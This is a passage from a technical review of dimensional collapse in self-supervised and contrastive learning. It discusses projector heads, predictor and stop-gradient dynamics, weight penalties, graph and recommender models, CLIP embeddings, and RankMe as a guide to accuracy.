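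The theory predicted that a trainable diagonal projector would do about as well as a full linear one, and it did. Changing the singular values helped by 8 points, while rotating the representation with an orthogonal projector did not help, which supports the same claim. The theory also predicted that a low-rank projector would be enough. But the same results would follow from any theory in which the projector should weaken or discard part of the representation, even if small singular values do not grow slowly.

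A fixed projector was not clearly expected to beat a trainable one. If training makes the projector low-rank anyway, setting it low-rank in advance should give the same result. The 1.6-point lead could be noise, or it could come from the missing feedback between the last two layers. If it comes from the missing feedback, the slice should have a more even spectrum than the embedding behind a trainable linear projector. Jing and colleagues plotted the spectrum of the whole representation, which did not collapse under DirectCLR, but this doesn't test the explanation because the channels outside the slice would vary whatever happened inside it.

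"Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning" attributes the failure of the random slice to alignment, saying that the encoder can adapt to a fixed slice but not to a changing one. Another explanation is that random slices eventually expose every channel to the loss. Each slice must also match views on its own, which may force channels to repeat the same information.

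The theory did not predict the lead of almost 4 points for the nonlinear projector over DirectCLR.

### Fixed and trainable projectors on smaller datasets

Gupta, Ajanthan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving the Role of Projection Head in Self-Supervised Learning*, repeated the comparison with a ResNet-50 on the smaller images of TinyImageNet, a 200-class version of ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels.

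| Projector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.07% | 54.78% | 35.04% |
| Fixed random | 90.75% | 63.25% | 46.40% |
| DirectCLR | 90.19% | 65.20% | 46.71% |
| Trainable | 91.11% | 68.01% | 50.64% |

DirectCLR scored about the same as an untrained random matrix, which agrees with the claim that only a projector's singular values matter. A random matrix that maps 2,048 numbers to 128 has 128 nonzero singular values, the largest only about 1.7 times the smallest, so it resembles a slice followed by a rotation. The similar scores also mean that the channels DirectCLR uses are not special.

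Gupta and colleagues say that their results contradict Jing and colleagues' claim that a fixed linear projector can beat a trainable linear one. In a nearest-neighbour test on TinyImageNet, which classifies an image by the labels of the closest training images, the trainable projector scored 38.44% and DirectCLR 33.08%. However, they report the same 38.44% in a comparison that uses a nonlinear projector, so it is unclear which kind produced it. If the projector was nonlinear, the result does not contradict the claim, because Jing and colleagues also found that a nonlinear projector did best.

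Training length may also explain part of the disagreement. Gupta and colleagues trained for 500 epochs and report that a fixed projector does better early in training, but a trainable one eventually overtakes it. Jing and colleagues trained on ImageNet for 100 epochs.

Gupta and colleagues found that fixed projectors improved accuracy on all three datasets, although they argue that a fixed projector cannot help in principle, because the encoder can learn to reach the same minimum of the loss as it would without one. Encoders that reach the same loss can still differ in the directions that the projector discards, and the benefit seems to come from those directions.

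### Rival accounts of the projector

The contrastive loss trains the embedding to ignore whatever the augmentations change, but some of that information may be useful later. Gupta and colleagues see a trainable projector as a way to select a subspace of the representation where the loss enforces this invariance, so that the rest of the representation can keep the information.

They tested the idea with linear projectors by splitting each representation into the part that the projector uses and the part that it sends to zero. The discarded part does not affect the loss. Yet on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and TinyImageNet, a linear probe on it did better than a probe on the embedding. On ImageNet, where they used SimSiam, a method without negative pairs, the probe on the discarded part did worse than the one on the embedding but far better than chance. These results show that the discarded part still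 holds useful information. However, in the SimCLR networks it has at least 1,920 dimensions and the embedding has 128, so the comparison is not fair because its probe has many more features to work with.

If the projector selects a subspace, optimizing it further before each encoder update should help. Gupta and colleagues took several small steps on the projector for every step on the encoder, and accuracy rose by 0.9 to 1.1 points on the three datasets. Faster training could also explain this gain, since they note that ordinary SimCLR needs nearly twice as much training to reach the same accuracy.

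Xue, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning*, start from the same conservation law as Jing and colleagues. Since each balanced layer has only the square root of the end-to-end singular value $s$, the representation weights features more evenly than the embedding does. They solved a model in which each input coordinate is $+\phi$ or $-\phi$, an augmentation randomises its sign with probability $\alpha$, and every coordinate also gets noise of variance $\sigma^2$. At the minimum of a contrastive loss with squared similarities, each feature that the network keeps has the end-to-end weight

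$$s = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,\phi}{\phi^2 + \sigma^2}$$

Without noise and with $\phi = 1$, a feature that augmentation never changes has weight 1 both before and after the projector. A feature with $\alpha = 0.75$ has weight 0.5 before the projector and 0.25 after it. The first feature's variance is therefore 4 times the second's in the representation and 16 times the second's in the embedding. The formula also gives low weight to features that are very weak or very strong in the training data.

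In this account, the representation is better when training gives too little weight to a feature that a later task needs. The result describes a network that has already reached the minimum, so slow growth of small singular values plays no part in it. But it depends on balanced layers, and the spectra of trained ResNets changed more abruptly between layers than balance would allow.

Xue and colleagues tested the account by pasting handwritten digits onto CIFAR-10 photographs and training a ResNet-18 with the SimCLR loss and a nonlinear projector. They then compared how accurately the digits could be recognised from the representation and from the embedding. The more often the augmentation deleted the digit from one view, the larger the representation's lead over the embedding. When they instead varied how visible the digits were, the representation's accuracy barely changed, while the embedding's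 rose and then fell, as the formula suggests. Strong weight decay shrank the representation's lead and could reverse it.

They also replaced the projector with a fixed one that divides the $i$-th number of the representation by $\kappa^{i-1}$, where $\kappa$ is slightly above 1. DirectCLR is an abrupt version of this, with weights that drop from 1 to 0 at the edge of the slice.

| Training and test | No projector | Trainable projector | Fixed reweighting |
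|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, digits on photographs | 77.0% | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| Contrastive with class labels, fine CIFAR-100 classes | 21.8% | 36.0% | 30.2% |
| Supervised, fine CIFAR-100 classes | 31.4% | 33.7% | 32.2% |
| Supervised, car photographs with shifted data | 82.2% | 86.1% | 87.0% |

Xue and colleagues conclude that reweighting accounts for all or most of the projector's benefit. Their results on digits and car photographs support this, but on the fine CIFAR-100 classes, reweighting recovered only about 60% of the gain in one case and a third in the other. Only the digits experiment used contrastive learning without labels.

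Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck*, describe the projector as a filter. Let $Z_1$ be the representation, $Z_2$ the embedding, $R$ the training target, which specifies the views that belong together, and $Y$ the labels of a later task. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. They prove that

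$$I(Y;Z_1) \geq I(Z_1;R) - I(Z_1;Z_2) + I(R;Y)$$

The minus sign suggests that the projector should pass on little of the representation, and the first term that it should keep what the loss needs. Without a projector, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the same, so $I(Z_1;Z_2)$ is as large as it can be. Ouyang and colleagues interpret DirectCLR as one way to reduce $I(Z_1;Z_2)$.

The bound is only a guaranteed minimum, so raising it need not raise the information the representation contains about the labels. The proof also assumes that $R$ adds no information about $Y$ once $Z_1$ is known. This assumption fails if the encoder has discarded class information that the pairing of views still contains.

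They tested the idea by restricting the projector in several ways. With SimCLR on CIFAR-100, probe accuracy was 58.12% without a restriction. It rose to 59.38% with a penalty on the estimated mutual information, to 60.16% with each output rounded to one of 30 values, and to 61.99% with only 0.1% of the projector's hidden units active. The gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100 were between 0.3 and 1.1 points. In each case, accuracy rose and then fell as they made the restriction stronger.

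The estimated bounds also tracked accuracy across projectors of different depths and widths, but this evidence does not distinguish the effect of information from that of rank. Ouyang and colleagues estimate entropy as $-\log\sum_k p_k^2$, where the $p_k$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of cosine similarities between inputs, divided by their sum. Like the logarithm of RankMe, this measures how many directions the outputs use.

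Manna and colleagues tried to test the bottleneck account by training without a projector while holding some of the encoder's 512 outputs at a constant value. Nearest-neighbour accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 52.5% with 32 outputs held at zero and 49.4% with 312 held at zero. With no outputs held constant, the network scored 52.8% without a projector and 56.3% with one. They conclude that the projector is more than an information bottleneck. But holding outputs constant removes information from the representation itself, while a projector restricts only what comes after the representation, so the experiment barely tests the account of Ouyang and colleagues.

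Ma, Hu and Wang (2023), in *Deciphering the Projection Head*, propose that the projector handles the part of the loss that pushes different inputs apart, so the encoder can focus on meaningful features.

### A test with class labels

*Guillotine Regularization* reports the closest thing to a deciding experiment. Bordes and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the SimCLR loss and a three-layer projector, but changed the definition of a positive pair. In one version, each pair consisted of two different images of the same class, so the training task matched the later classification task.

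A probe on the representation can beat one on the projector's output by as much as 30 points when training pairs come from ordinary augmentations. The projector's output did better on ImageNet when the pairs were images of the same class. The representation's lead shrank on several tasks when the pairs were images that a pretrained network placed close together.

The projector's benefit therefore depends on the mismatch between the training task and the later task. A collapse that damaged the embedding for every purpose would not explain the reversal. If anything, class-based pairs should make the embedding collapse more, because photographs of two different dogs vary along many more directions than two crops of one photograph. Measuring the embeddings' spectra would show whether the more useful output also had the lower rank.

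The network computes the embedding from the representation, so the embedding cannot contain more information about the labels. The reversal must therefore come from how easily a linear probe can use the information. A theory about the amount of information does not explain this, but the account of Xue and colleagues does. In their account, uneven weights hurt when training neglects the feature that a later task needs and help when training emphasises it. Their theorem gives conditions for both outcomes.

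Their own results agree only partly. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, using the labels of its 20 broad classes to form positive pairs. The representation beat the embedding by 10.3 points on the 100 fine classes and by only 1.6 points on the broad classes, so its lead shrank but did not reverse when the training and evaluation tasks matched. The subspace account of Gupta and colleagues also predicts a smaller lead in that case, because when the loss favors the features the task needs, the projector has fewer useful features to protect from it.

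### Penalties on the weights

Another approach keeps the network as it is and pushes its singular values up directly. Saheb Pasand, Moravej and colleagues (2024), in *WERank*, add a penalty to every layer:

$$\sum_l \alpha_l\,\|W_l^TW_l - I\|_F$$

The penalty is lowest when all the singular values of each layer are 1. Researchers first tested it by repeating the toy simulations of Jing and colleagues with InfoNCE and two losses without negative pairs. In the two-layer 16-by-16 network, the penalty raised the singular values that would otherwise have lagged. In a single layer with noise on half of the directions, it helped less as the noise grew stronger.

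They tested accuracy only on graph data, where the network learns a representation for each node, and only with BGRL, a version of BYOL for graphs. Where they tracked rank, the penalty brought both the representation and the embedding to full rank. On nine of eleven datasets, the gain in accuracy was smaller than the standard deviation across 20 runs, and on the large ogbn-arXiv citation graph, accuracy fell from 71.74% to 71.62%. They call the improvement "marginal". Gains were larger under very weak augmentation. At 5% of the usual strength, the penalty raised accuracy on ogbn-arXiv from 66.94% to 70.03%, still below the 71.74% reached with ordinary augmentation and no penalty.

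Manna and colleagues argue that penalizing every layer restricts the encoder too much. They apply a similar penalty, $\alpha\|WW^T - I\|_F^2$ with $\alpha = 0.1$, to the last layer only.

| Network and dataset | No penalty | All layers | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| With projector, CIFAR-10 | 86.1% | 86.5% | 86.3% |
| With projector, CIFAR-100 | 56.3% | 56.8% | 57.5% |
| No projector, CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
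| No projector, CIFAR-100 | 52.8% | 52.6% | 53.1% |
| No projector, ImageNet-100 | 45.82% | 44.68% | 46.82% |
| DirectCLR, CIFAR-10 | 85.2% | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| DirectCLR, CIFAR-100 | 53.2% | 53.0% | 53.2% |

The last-layer penalty did better than the penalty on all layers in six of the seven rows, but most differences are below one point and have no error ranges. Two equivalent ImageNet runs by Jing and colleagues differed by 0.7 points by chance alone, so gains of this size are weak evidence that one penalty is better.

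On CIFAR-100, adding a projector improved accuracy by 3.5 points, while adding the last-layer penalty to a network without a projector improved it by 0.3 points. The penalty did raise the small singular values of the encoder's output, so raising them provides little of the projector's benefit, at least at this penalty strength.

Even a large gain would not identify the cause of the collapse. Adding the squared penalty to both layers of the balanced contrastive model gives

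$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = x\sigma^3 + 4\alpha\,\sigma(1-\sigma^2)$$

With $x = 1$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and a starting value of $\sigma = 0.1$, a singular value takes a time of 37.5 to double without the penalty and about 1.7 with it. The penalty speeds up a slow direction because it adds much more to the growth rate than the loss does. In a single layer where augmentation makes $x$ negative, the same penalty changes the equation to $d\sigma/dt = \sigma\,(x + 0.4(1-\sigma^2))$. At $x = -0.2$, the singular value settles at 0.71 instead of vanishing, but at $x = -0.5$ it still decays. The penalty can therefore repair both kinds of collapse unless augmentation is too strong, which matches the toy simulations of Saheb Pasand and colleagues.

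Both groups kept the penalty in the loss throughout training, and switching it off partway through would be more informative. If a direction was only slow to grow, it should keep its new strength and continue growing, but if the loss suppresses it, it should shrink again.

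## Collapse in methods without negative pairs and in graph and recommender models

Little of the contrastive growth law is specific to contrastive learning. The law arises because the gradient on one weight matrix passes through a second trained matrix that is weak along the same direction. Other training methods also multiply trained matrices together, so weak directions may grow more slowly there too. A low-rank output is not enough to show this effect, because strong augmentation, weight decay or uneven data can produce the same spectrum.

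### Predictor and stop-gradient

BYOL and SimSiam train without negative pairs. Like SimCLR, they pass two views of an image through an encoder and projector. They then pass one of the two outputs through another small network, the predictor, which is trained to predict the other output, called the target. A stop-gradient treats the target as a constant during the update, so no gradient flows back through it. SimSiam uses one network to produce both outputs, while BYOL produces the target with a second network whose weights are a slow moving average of the first network's weights.

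A constant output is perfectly predictable, so complete collapse minimises the loss in methods without negative pairs. Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding self-supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, used a linear model to explain why training avoids it. Halvagal, Laborieux and Zenke (2022), in *Implicit variance regularization in non-contrastive SSL*, reduced the argument to one equation per direction.

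Let $z$ be the output along one direction and let the predictor multiply it by $p$. If the two views agree, the prediction is $pz$, the target is $z$, and the loss is $(1-p)^2z^2/2$. An ordinary gradient acts on both copies of $z$, and shrinking $z$ always lowers the loss, so $z$ decays at the rate $(1-p)^2z$. With the stop-gradient, only the prediction can move. If $p$ is below 1, the prediction falls short of the target, and training enlarges $z$ to close the gap. The error $(1-p)z$ gains a factor of $p$ on its way back through the predictor:

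$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p)\,z$$

Without a predictor, $p = 1$ and the network does not learn. In simulations of a small linear network, Halvagal and colleagues saw exponential decay without the stop-gradient and no learning without the predictor, as the equations predict.

Practical versions use cosine similarity, and the theory fits them less well. It predicts that a network with cosine loss and no predictor learns very slowly but does not collapse, whereas in practice SimSiam and BYOL collapse without a predictor. *Implicit Contrastive Representation Learning with Guided Stop-gradient* (2025) reports that a different rule for placing the stop-gradient prevents this collapse, although accuracy is still higher with a predictor.

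Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, proved that linear networks always collapse if training uses neither a stop-gradient nor a moving average. Some of the earlier proofs had assumed that certain eigenvalues stay away from zero, which is doubtful for the directions at risk of collapse. Ponce and colleagues also proved that training with a stop-gradient or a moving average does not follow the gradient of any smooth function. There is therefore no loss surface to descend, so the distinction between collapsed minima and saddles does not carry over. The points where training can come to rest are generally stable, but in simulations with one-dimensional inputs some runs ended at trivial solutions.

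Some directions can also collapse despite the stop-gradient. In the toy classification model of *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026), all the class embeddings merged without the stop-gradient, and some could still merge in a single run with it.

### Eigenvalues as learning-rate multipliers

Tian, Chen and Ganguli also let the predictor learn. Suppose the data have variance 1 in every direction, augmentation adds noise of variance $c$, both networks learn at the same rate, and weight decay has strength $\gamma$. Let $f$ be the variance that the encoder's weights give to clean data along one direction. For SimSiam, the equations are

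$$\frac{df}{dt} = 2pf\,[1-(1+c)p] - 2\gamma f, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = f\,[1-(1+c)p] - \gamma p$$

The difference $f - p^2$ stays constant without weight decay and fades at the rate $2\gamma$ with it. This is the conservation law for adjacent layers again, with the predictor as the second layer. Once $f = p^2$,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p^2\,[1-(1+c)p] - \gamma p$$

For small $p$ and no weight decay, the growth rate is proportional to $p^2$, as it is to $s^2$ in the balanced contrastive network. Unlike in that network, every direction here converges to the same finite value, $1/(1+c)$, so a weak direction takes longer to reach it but does not stop short.

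Weight decay can stop a direction from growing. With $c = 0$ and weight decay $\gamma = 0.05$, a direction that starts above $p = 0.053$ grows to 0.947, and one that starts lower decays to zero. If $\gamma$ exceeds 0.25, every direction decays. With the same weight decay and a growth matrix of strength 1, the contrastive model has nearly the same threshold, 0.05.

Tian, Chen and Ganguli derived DirectPred from this analysis. It sets the predictor from the covariance of the outputs instead of training it. Each predictor eigenvalue $p$ is the square root of $f$, plus a small amount that speeds up learning in the weakest directions. Without that addition, $p = \sqrt{f}$ holds from the start. Halvagal and colleagues describe the predictor's eigenvalues in this setting as learning-rate multipliers, because each eigenvalue sets how fast its direction learns.

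They then removed the multiplier. Their IsoLoss has the same numerical value as the ordinary squared-distance loss, but it places the prediction inside the stop-gradient, so the error reaches $z$ without passing through the predictor. The equation becomes $dz/dt = (1-p)z$. The target is still $p = 1$, and only the route there changes. For two directions that start at 0.1 and 0.01, with no noise or weight decay, the equations give:

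| Loss | Growth of $p$ | Time for the strong direction to reach 0.5 | Weak direction at that time | Time for the weak direction to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary squared distance | $p^2(1-p)$ | 10.2 | 0.011 | 102.6 |
| IsoLoss | $p(1-p)$ | 2.2 | 0.083 | 4.6 |

Removing the multiplier turns the two-layer law into the one-layer law. The weak direction's delay then depends on the logarithm of its starting value.

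Halvagal and colleagues tested the idea on a ResNet-18. With a squared-distance loss and a DirectPred predictor, the eigenvalues settled near 1, and IsoLoss made them do so faster. With a cosine loss, IsoLoss also made the weak directions grow much sooner. BYOL with its usual trained, nonlinear predictor only partly matched the theory. Its eigenvalues rose one by one under the cosine loss, a pattern Simon and colleagues had not immediately found in BYOL, but stayed spread over a wide range under the squared-distance loss.

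Their weight decay experiments test the theory more sharply. With weight decay added to the squared-distance equations, DirectPred has a threshold below which directions shrink to zero. IsoLoss has no threshold, because its equation becomes $dp/dt = p(1-\gamma-p)$ and every direction settles at the same lower value, $1-\gamma$. In the trained networks, stronger weight decay left fewer directions in use under DirectPred, while under IsoLoss it lowered all the eigenvalues without removing the weak ones.

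IsoLoss also trained stably without BYOL's moving average, reaching 91.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while DirectPred failed without it, reaching 12.1%. This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of slow growth than any published InfoNCE experiment, because it changes the multiplier but not the targets. However, it uses a predictor that Halvagal and colleagues tied to the outputs by construction, and their theorems assume a linear network with Gaussian inputs.

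### Encoders that start weaker than the predictor

A trained predictor can start out stronger than the encoder's output. *Drive vs. Decay* analyses this case for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict the representation of one part of an input from another part. It starts close to complete collapse, with tiny encoder weights and a predictor of ordinary size. Each direction then has a driving force, which comes from the agreement between prediction and target, and a decaying force, which grows with the predictor's size. A direction escapes collapse if the ratio of drive to decay is above 1.

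In the simplest case, the data are unmasked with variance 1 and the predictor multiplies by $p$. The drive is then $p$ and the decay is $p^2$, so the ratio of drive to decay is $1/p$. Without a moving average, the growth rate is $p - p^2$, the same expression as in Halvagal's equation.

| Predictor size $p$ | Ratio of drive to decay | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
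| 1.5 | 0.67 | −0.75 |

The encoder therefore always escapes from zero when the predictor is very small, though slowly, and shrinks back to zero when the predictor is large. Masking also changes the ratio because it weakens the link between the visible part and the target, while a moving average changes only the speed.

The paper also proves that the predictor barely changes during this phase. While the encoder's weights grow to size $\delta$, the predictor changes by an amount of order $\delta^2$. So $p$ is effectively constant, and two directions with the same drive and decay keep the ratio they started with. Unbalanced contrastive layers behave the same way, with the weaker layer doing nearly all the learning. The gap between directions widens as the contrastive law describes only if the predictor is also small along weak directions, either by design, as in DirectPred, or because weight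 decay has brought the predictor and encoder into balance.

Directions with a ratio below 1 stay collapsed however long the model trains. The number of directions with a ratio above 1 limits the rank of the learned representation. Experiments on more than 800 variants of a JEPA for tabular data, with linear encoders, found the predicted boundary between collapse and learning. Those runs used the AdamW optimiser, so they support the predicted location of the boundary more than the predicted growth rates.

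### SimSiam networks that are too small for their data

The linear models contain nothing about how much data a network must fit. Li, Efros and Pathak (2022), in *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning*, found that this matters a great deal for SimSiam. They trained several networks on ImageNet, each for 500,000 steps:

| Network | Parameters | Representation size | Linear probe accuracy |
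|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 million | 512 | 30.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 21.8 million | 512 | 16.8% |
| 50 layers, ResNet-18's block type | 31.9 million | 512 | 17.5% |
| 26 layers, ResNet-50's block type | 16.0 million | 2,048 | 61.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 2,048 | 68.1% |

Extra layers made the narrow networks worse, and Li, Efros and Pathak conclude that width matters more than depth or parameter count. The wide networks also have four times as many outputs, which gives a linear probe more features to use. The extra outputs cannot fully explain the wide networks' advantage, because the narrow networks' spectra also collapsed.

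They varied the difficulty of the data by training ResNet-18 on different-sized subsets of ImageNet for the same number of steps. With 1% of the images there was no collapse. From 5% upwards, roughly the last 80 of the 512 singular values fell to zero, and most of the others shrank as the subset grew. Nearest-neighbour accuracy peaked at 5% for ResNet-18 and at 10% for ResNet-34, and the training loss did not predict the decline that followed.

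Their measure of collapse adds up the singular values from largest to smallest, divides each running total by the final sum, and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{i}\sigma_j}{\sum_{k=1}^{d}\sigma_k}$$

The score is close to 0.5 for an even spectrum with many directions and 1 if a single direction holds everything. Across 22 trained networks, the score alone explained 21% of the variation in probe accuracy and the training loss alone explained 6%. Together they explained 95%, because a collapsed network can reach a low loss by making its outputs easy to predict.

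Slow growth does not explain these results well. Li, Efros and Pathak plotted the spectrum at checkpoints throughout training, and in the narrow networks more and more singular values fell towards zero. If a direction were only growing slowly, its singular value would stay the same or rise slowly. Falling values are consistent with a direction below the weight decay threshold, or with a loss that rewards predictability, but neither explains why more images should make collapse worse.

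Changing the order of the data prevented most of the damage from collapse. The researchers split ImageNet into 100 chunks and trained on each in turn, discarding it before moving to the next. Accuracy rose from 30.0% to 44.5% for ResNet-18 and from 16.8% to 45.0% for ResNet-34, but fell from 68.1% to 55.9% for ResNet-50, which had not collapsed. When they trained on chunks for the first 40% of the run and then switched to the usual repeated passes, collapse began to increase right after the switch, though ResNet-18 later recovered and reached 48.3%. Something in ordinary training was therefore shrinking directions that had already grown, since directions that were merely slow to develop should have kept growing.

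Neither BYOL nor MoCo-v3, a contrastive method, collapsed with ResNet-18. BYOL reached about 47.5% and MoCo-v3 reached 53.8%. Li, Efros and Pathak attribute BYOL's lack of collapse to its moving average, since that is its main difference from SimSiam. The stability analysis in *Drive vs. Decay* does not explain this result, because in that analysis a moving average cannot turn a collapsing direction into a growing one.

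### Graph contrastive learning

Graph contrastive learning applies InfoNCE to graphs such as molecules or social networks. An augmentation deletes some nodes, edges or features. A graph neural network then mixes each node's features with those of its neighbours through a series of convolution layers, and a pooling step averages or sums the resulting node features into one embedding. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On Understanding and Mitigating the Dimensional Collapse of Graph Contrastive Learning*, attribute dimensional collapse to the convolution layers and the pooling.

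Their argument about pooling starts from the similarity of positive pairs. Suppose one view of a five-node ring drops the fourth node and the other drops the fifth. Each pooled embedding is then a sum over four nodes, three of which appear in both views. If the node features are perpendicular and of equal length, and the random weights preserve angles, the cosine similarity is already 0.75 before training.

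Sun and colleagues prove a lower bound of this kind for rings of any size. The bound is always at least two-thirds. It is 0.69 when a tenth of the nodes are missing and only 0.75 when half are, so it gives little information about the effect of stronger augmentation.

Positive pairs can be similar without collapse, which also requires some coordinates to dominate. The InfoNCE gradient on one view contains the other view's embedding, so coordinates with large values in both views receive large updates. Sun and colleagues infer that these "prominent" coordinates grow until they dominate. But this growth is proportional to size, which by itself leaves the ratios between coordinates unchanged. The gradient also subtracts the negatives' embeddings with the same total weight, so if a coordinate is large in every graph, most of its update cancels.

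Their argument about convolution layers is much closer to that of Jing and colleagues. They drop the activation functions and pooling and apply the theorem of Arora and colleagues to the product of the weight matrices. If the growth matrix is fixed, this gives the contrastive growth law for several layers, so the mechanism is the same and would apply to any stack of linear layers. The graph structure changes only the input to the weights, through the repeated mixing of neighbours.

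Sun and colleagues propose setting the prominent coordinates of one view to zero, which gave better graph classification than the other unsupervised methods on eight of nine datasets. Masking random coordinates also helped, though less, so some of the gain may come from a general dropout effect. On node classification, which involves no pooling, the method was behind the best competitor on three of four datasets. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that their remedy mainly addresses pooling. They report accuracy but not the spectrum of the trained embeddings, so the experiments do not test the growth argument.

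### Recommender models

Models that predict clicks on advertisements store a trainable vector, or embedding, for every value of every categorical field, such as device type or website. A factorisation machine, one of the basic designs, scores an example by adding the dot products between all pairs of its embeddings. The labels are real clicks, so training is supervised and uses no views or augmentations.

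Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding DNNs in Feature Interaction Models*, measured the RankMe of the joined embeddings, with and without an added neural network:

| Model | Avazu dataset | Criteo dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Factorisation machine | 89.12 | 70.13 |
| With a network in parallel | 166.78 | 181.56 |
| With a network on top | 160.57 | 72.93 |

The network on top hardly changed the result on Criteo, although Wang and colleagues conclude that both designs substantially reduce collapse.

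Their explanation begins with the gradient of the score. For the embedding $v_i$ of field $i$ it is

$$\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial v_i} = \sum_{j \neq i} v_j$$

Each update therefore moves an embedding only within the span of the other embeddings in the same example. On Criteo this restriction can hardly have any effect at the start of training. The embeddings have 10 dimensions, and a RankMe above 180 requires at least 19 fields, so the other 18 or more random vectors already span the whole space. The relative strength of the directions must matter more. Wang and colleagues measured the gradients during training on Avazu and found that those of the plain factorisation machine lay mostly in their 30 strongest directions. Adding a parallel network, whose gradient does not depend on the other embeddings in this way, spread the gradients over many more directions.

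With only two fields, a factorisation machine is a two-layer linear network, because its table of scores is the product of two trained matrices, one per field. Along an aligned, balanced direction, the singular value $s$ of this table follows $ds/dt = 2gs$, where $g$ is the strength of the prediction error along that direction. Weak directions grow in proportion to their size, as in the supervised network of Saxe and colleagues, but without the additional factor of $s$ in the contrastive law. The ratio between the singular values of two directions with the same $g$ therefore stays constant. The concentrated gradients could thus reflect a few strong patterns in the click data as well as the coupling between embeddings.

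*From Feature Interaction to Feature Generation* (2025) reports less collapse when a click model learns to generate features instead of only predicting clicks. However, it compares the stored embeddings of the click-only model with the output of an encoder added to the generative model, so it does not show that the stored embeddings themselves became less collapsed.

### Image-text models and text embeddings

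CLIP and its relatives use a contrastive loss to match photographs with their captions, with one encoder for each. The singular values of their raw embeddings can be misleading because they include the effect of the average embedding. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) measured a CLIP model on MSCOCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and found that one direction accounted for about half of the variation in each encoder's raw embeddings. This was the direction of the average embedding, so subtracting the average removes it.

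*Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) compared all 30 pairings of five image encoders with six text encoders. RankMe rose substantially with the size of the text encoder, for both image and text embeddings, and hardly changed with the size of the image encoder. The text encoder plausibly affects the image embeddings because the contrastive gradient on an image embedding is mostly a weighted sum of text embeddings, so the gradient is small in directions that the captions do not use. Each set of embeddings limits the growth of the other, as in the factorisation machine, but final RankMe values cannot show how the directions grew. RankMe also does not subtract the average embedding, so a change in that average could explain part of the trend.

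*Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) reports a collapse in networks' sensitivity to small changes in their input. CLIP, DINOv2 (which has no negative pairs) and MAE (which reconstructs hidden parts of images) responded strongly along only a few directions, while Barlow Twins and VICReg responded more evenly. In CLIP and DINOv2, the sensitivity dropped in the middle of the network, at blocks 5 to 8, and DINOv2's effective rank briefly fell to 4. A cause at the loss, such as a weak last layer, would not produce that pattern. An insensitive network can still have outputs that vary in many directions across a varied set of images.

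*Learning to Compress* (2025) measured the covariance spectrum of embeddings from language models trained to condense long passages into a few memory tokens. It found dimensional collapse and attributes it to the compression task. Collapse was worse when the model learned to predict only the correct next token than when it learned to match a full probability distribution, which retains more information about rare tokens. This explanation depends on what information the training signal contains and doesn't involve singular values growing at different rates.

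### Shared mechanism or shared symptom

The predictor studies are the only ones that include both a derivation of the extra slowdown of weak directions and experiments showing what happens without it. In graph networks, the slowdown has been derived but not measured. In recommender models, the equations imply a weaker, proportional form of growth.

| Case | What loses directions | Cause proposed | Growth tied to size |
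|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor tied to the outputs (Halvagal and colleagues) | Representation | Predictor eigenvalues slow weak directions | Yes, with the contrastive model's extra factor, and tested by removing it |
| Encoder much weaker than the predictor (*Drive vs. Decay*) | Representation | Decay exceeds drive | Proportional only, with permanent loss below the threshold |
| Small SimSiam networks (Li, Efros and Pathak) | Representation | Too little capacity for the data | Not shown, and the weak directions shrink |
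| Graph networks (Sun and colleagues) | Graph embeddings | Pooling and convolution layers | Derived but not measured |
| Factorisation machines (Wang and colleagues) | Stored embeddings | Gradients confined to a few directions | Proportional in the equations, with only the gradients measured |
| Image-text models | Embeddings or sensitivity | Varies by study | Not measured |
| Compressed text embeddings | Embeddings | Compression and the choice of loss | Not measured |

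## Whether low rank harms later tasks, and what raising it gains

Dimensional collapse is a practical problem only if the lost directions would have been useful later. The projector experiments gave mixed evidence on this. Adding a projector to SimCLR raised the representation's small singular values and its accuracy, but a penalty that raised the small singular values without a projector improved accuracy little.

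### Effective rank as a guide to accuracy

Garrido and colleagues introduced RankMe so that researchers could choose between training runs without labels. To test it, they trained ResNet-50 encoders on ImageNet for 100 epochs with SimCLR, VICReg, two variants of VICReg, and DINO. DINO uses no negative pairs and trains a network to match the cluster assignments of a slowly changing copy of itself. Within each method, they varied general settings, such as the learning rate, and settings that affect rank directly, such as SimCLR's temperature. Their experiments covered 110 networks. They measured RankMe on the embeddings and compared it with linear probe accuracy on the representations, for ImageNet and ten other datasets.

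Among networks trained with the same method, those with higher rank generally had higher accuracy, most clearly for DINO. Low-rank networks did worse, but the highest rank did not always give the best result, so Garrido and colleagues call high rank necessary but not sufficient for good performance. They show the relation between rank and accuracy in scatter plots. The correlation above 0.99 that they report is instead between a network's rank on ImageNet and its rank on other datasets.

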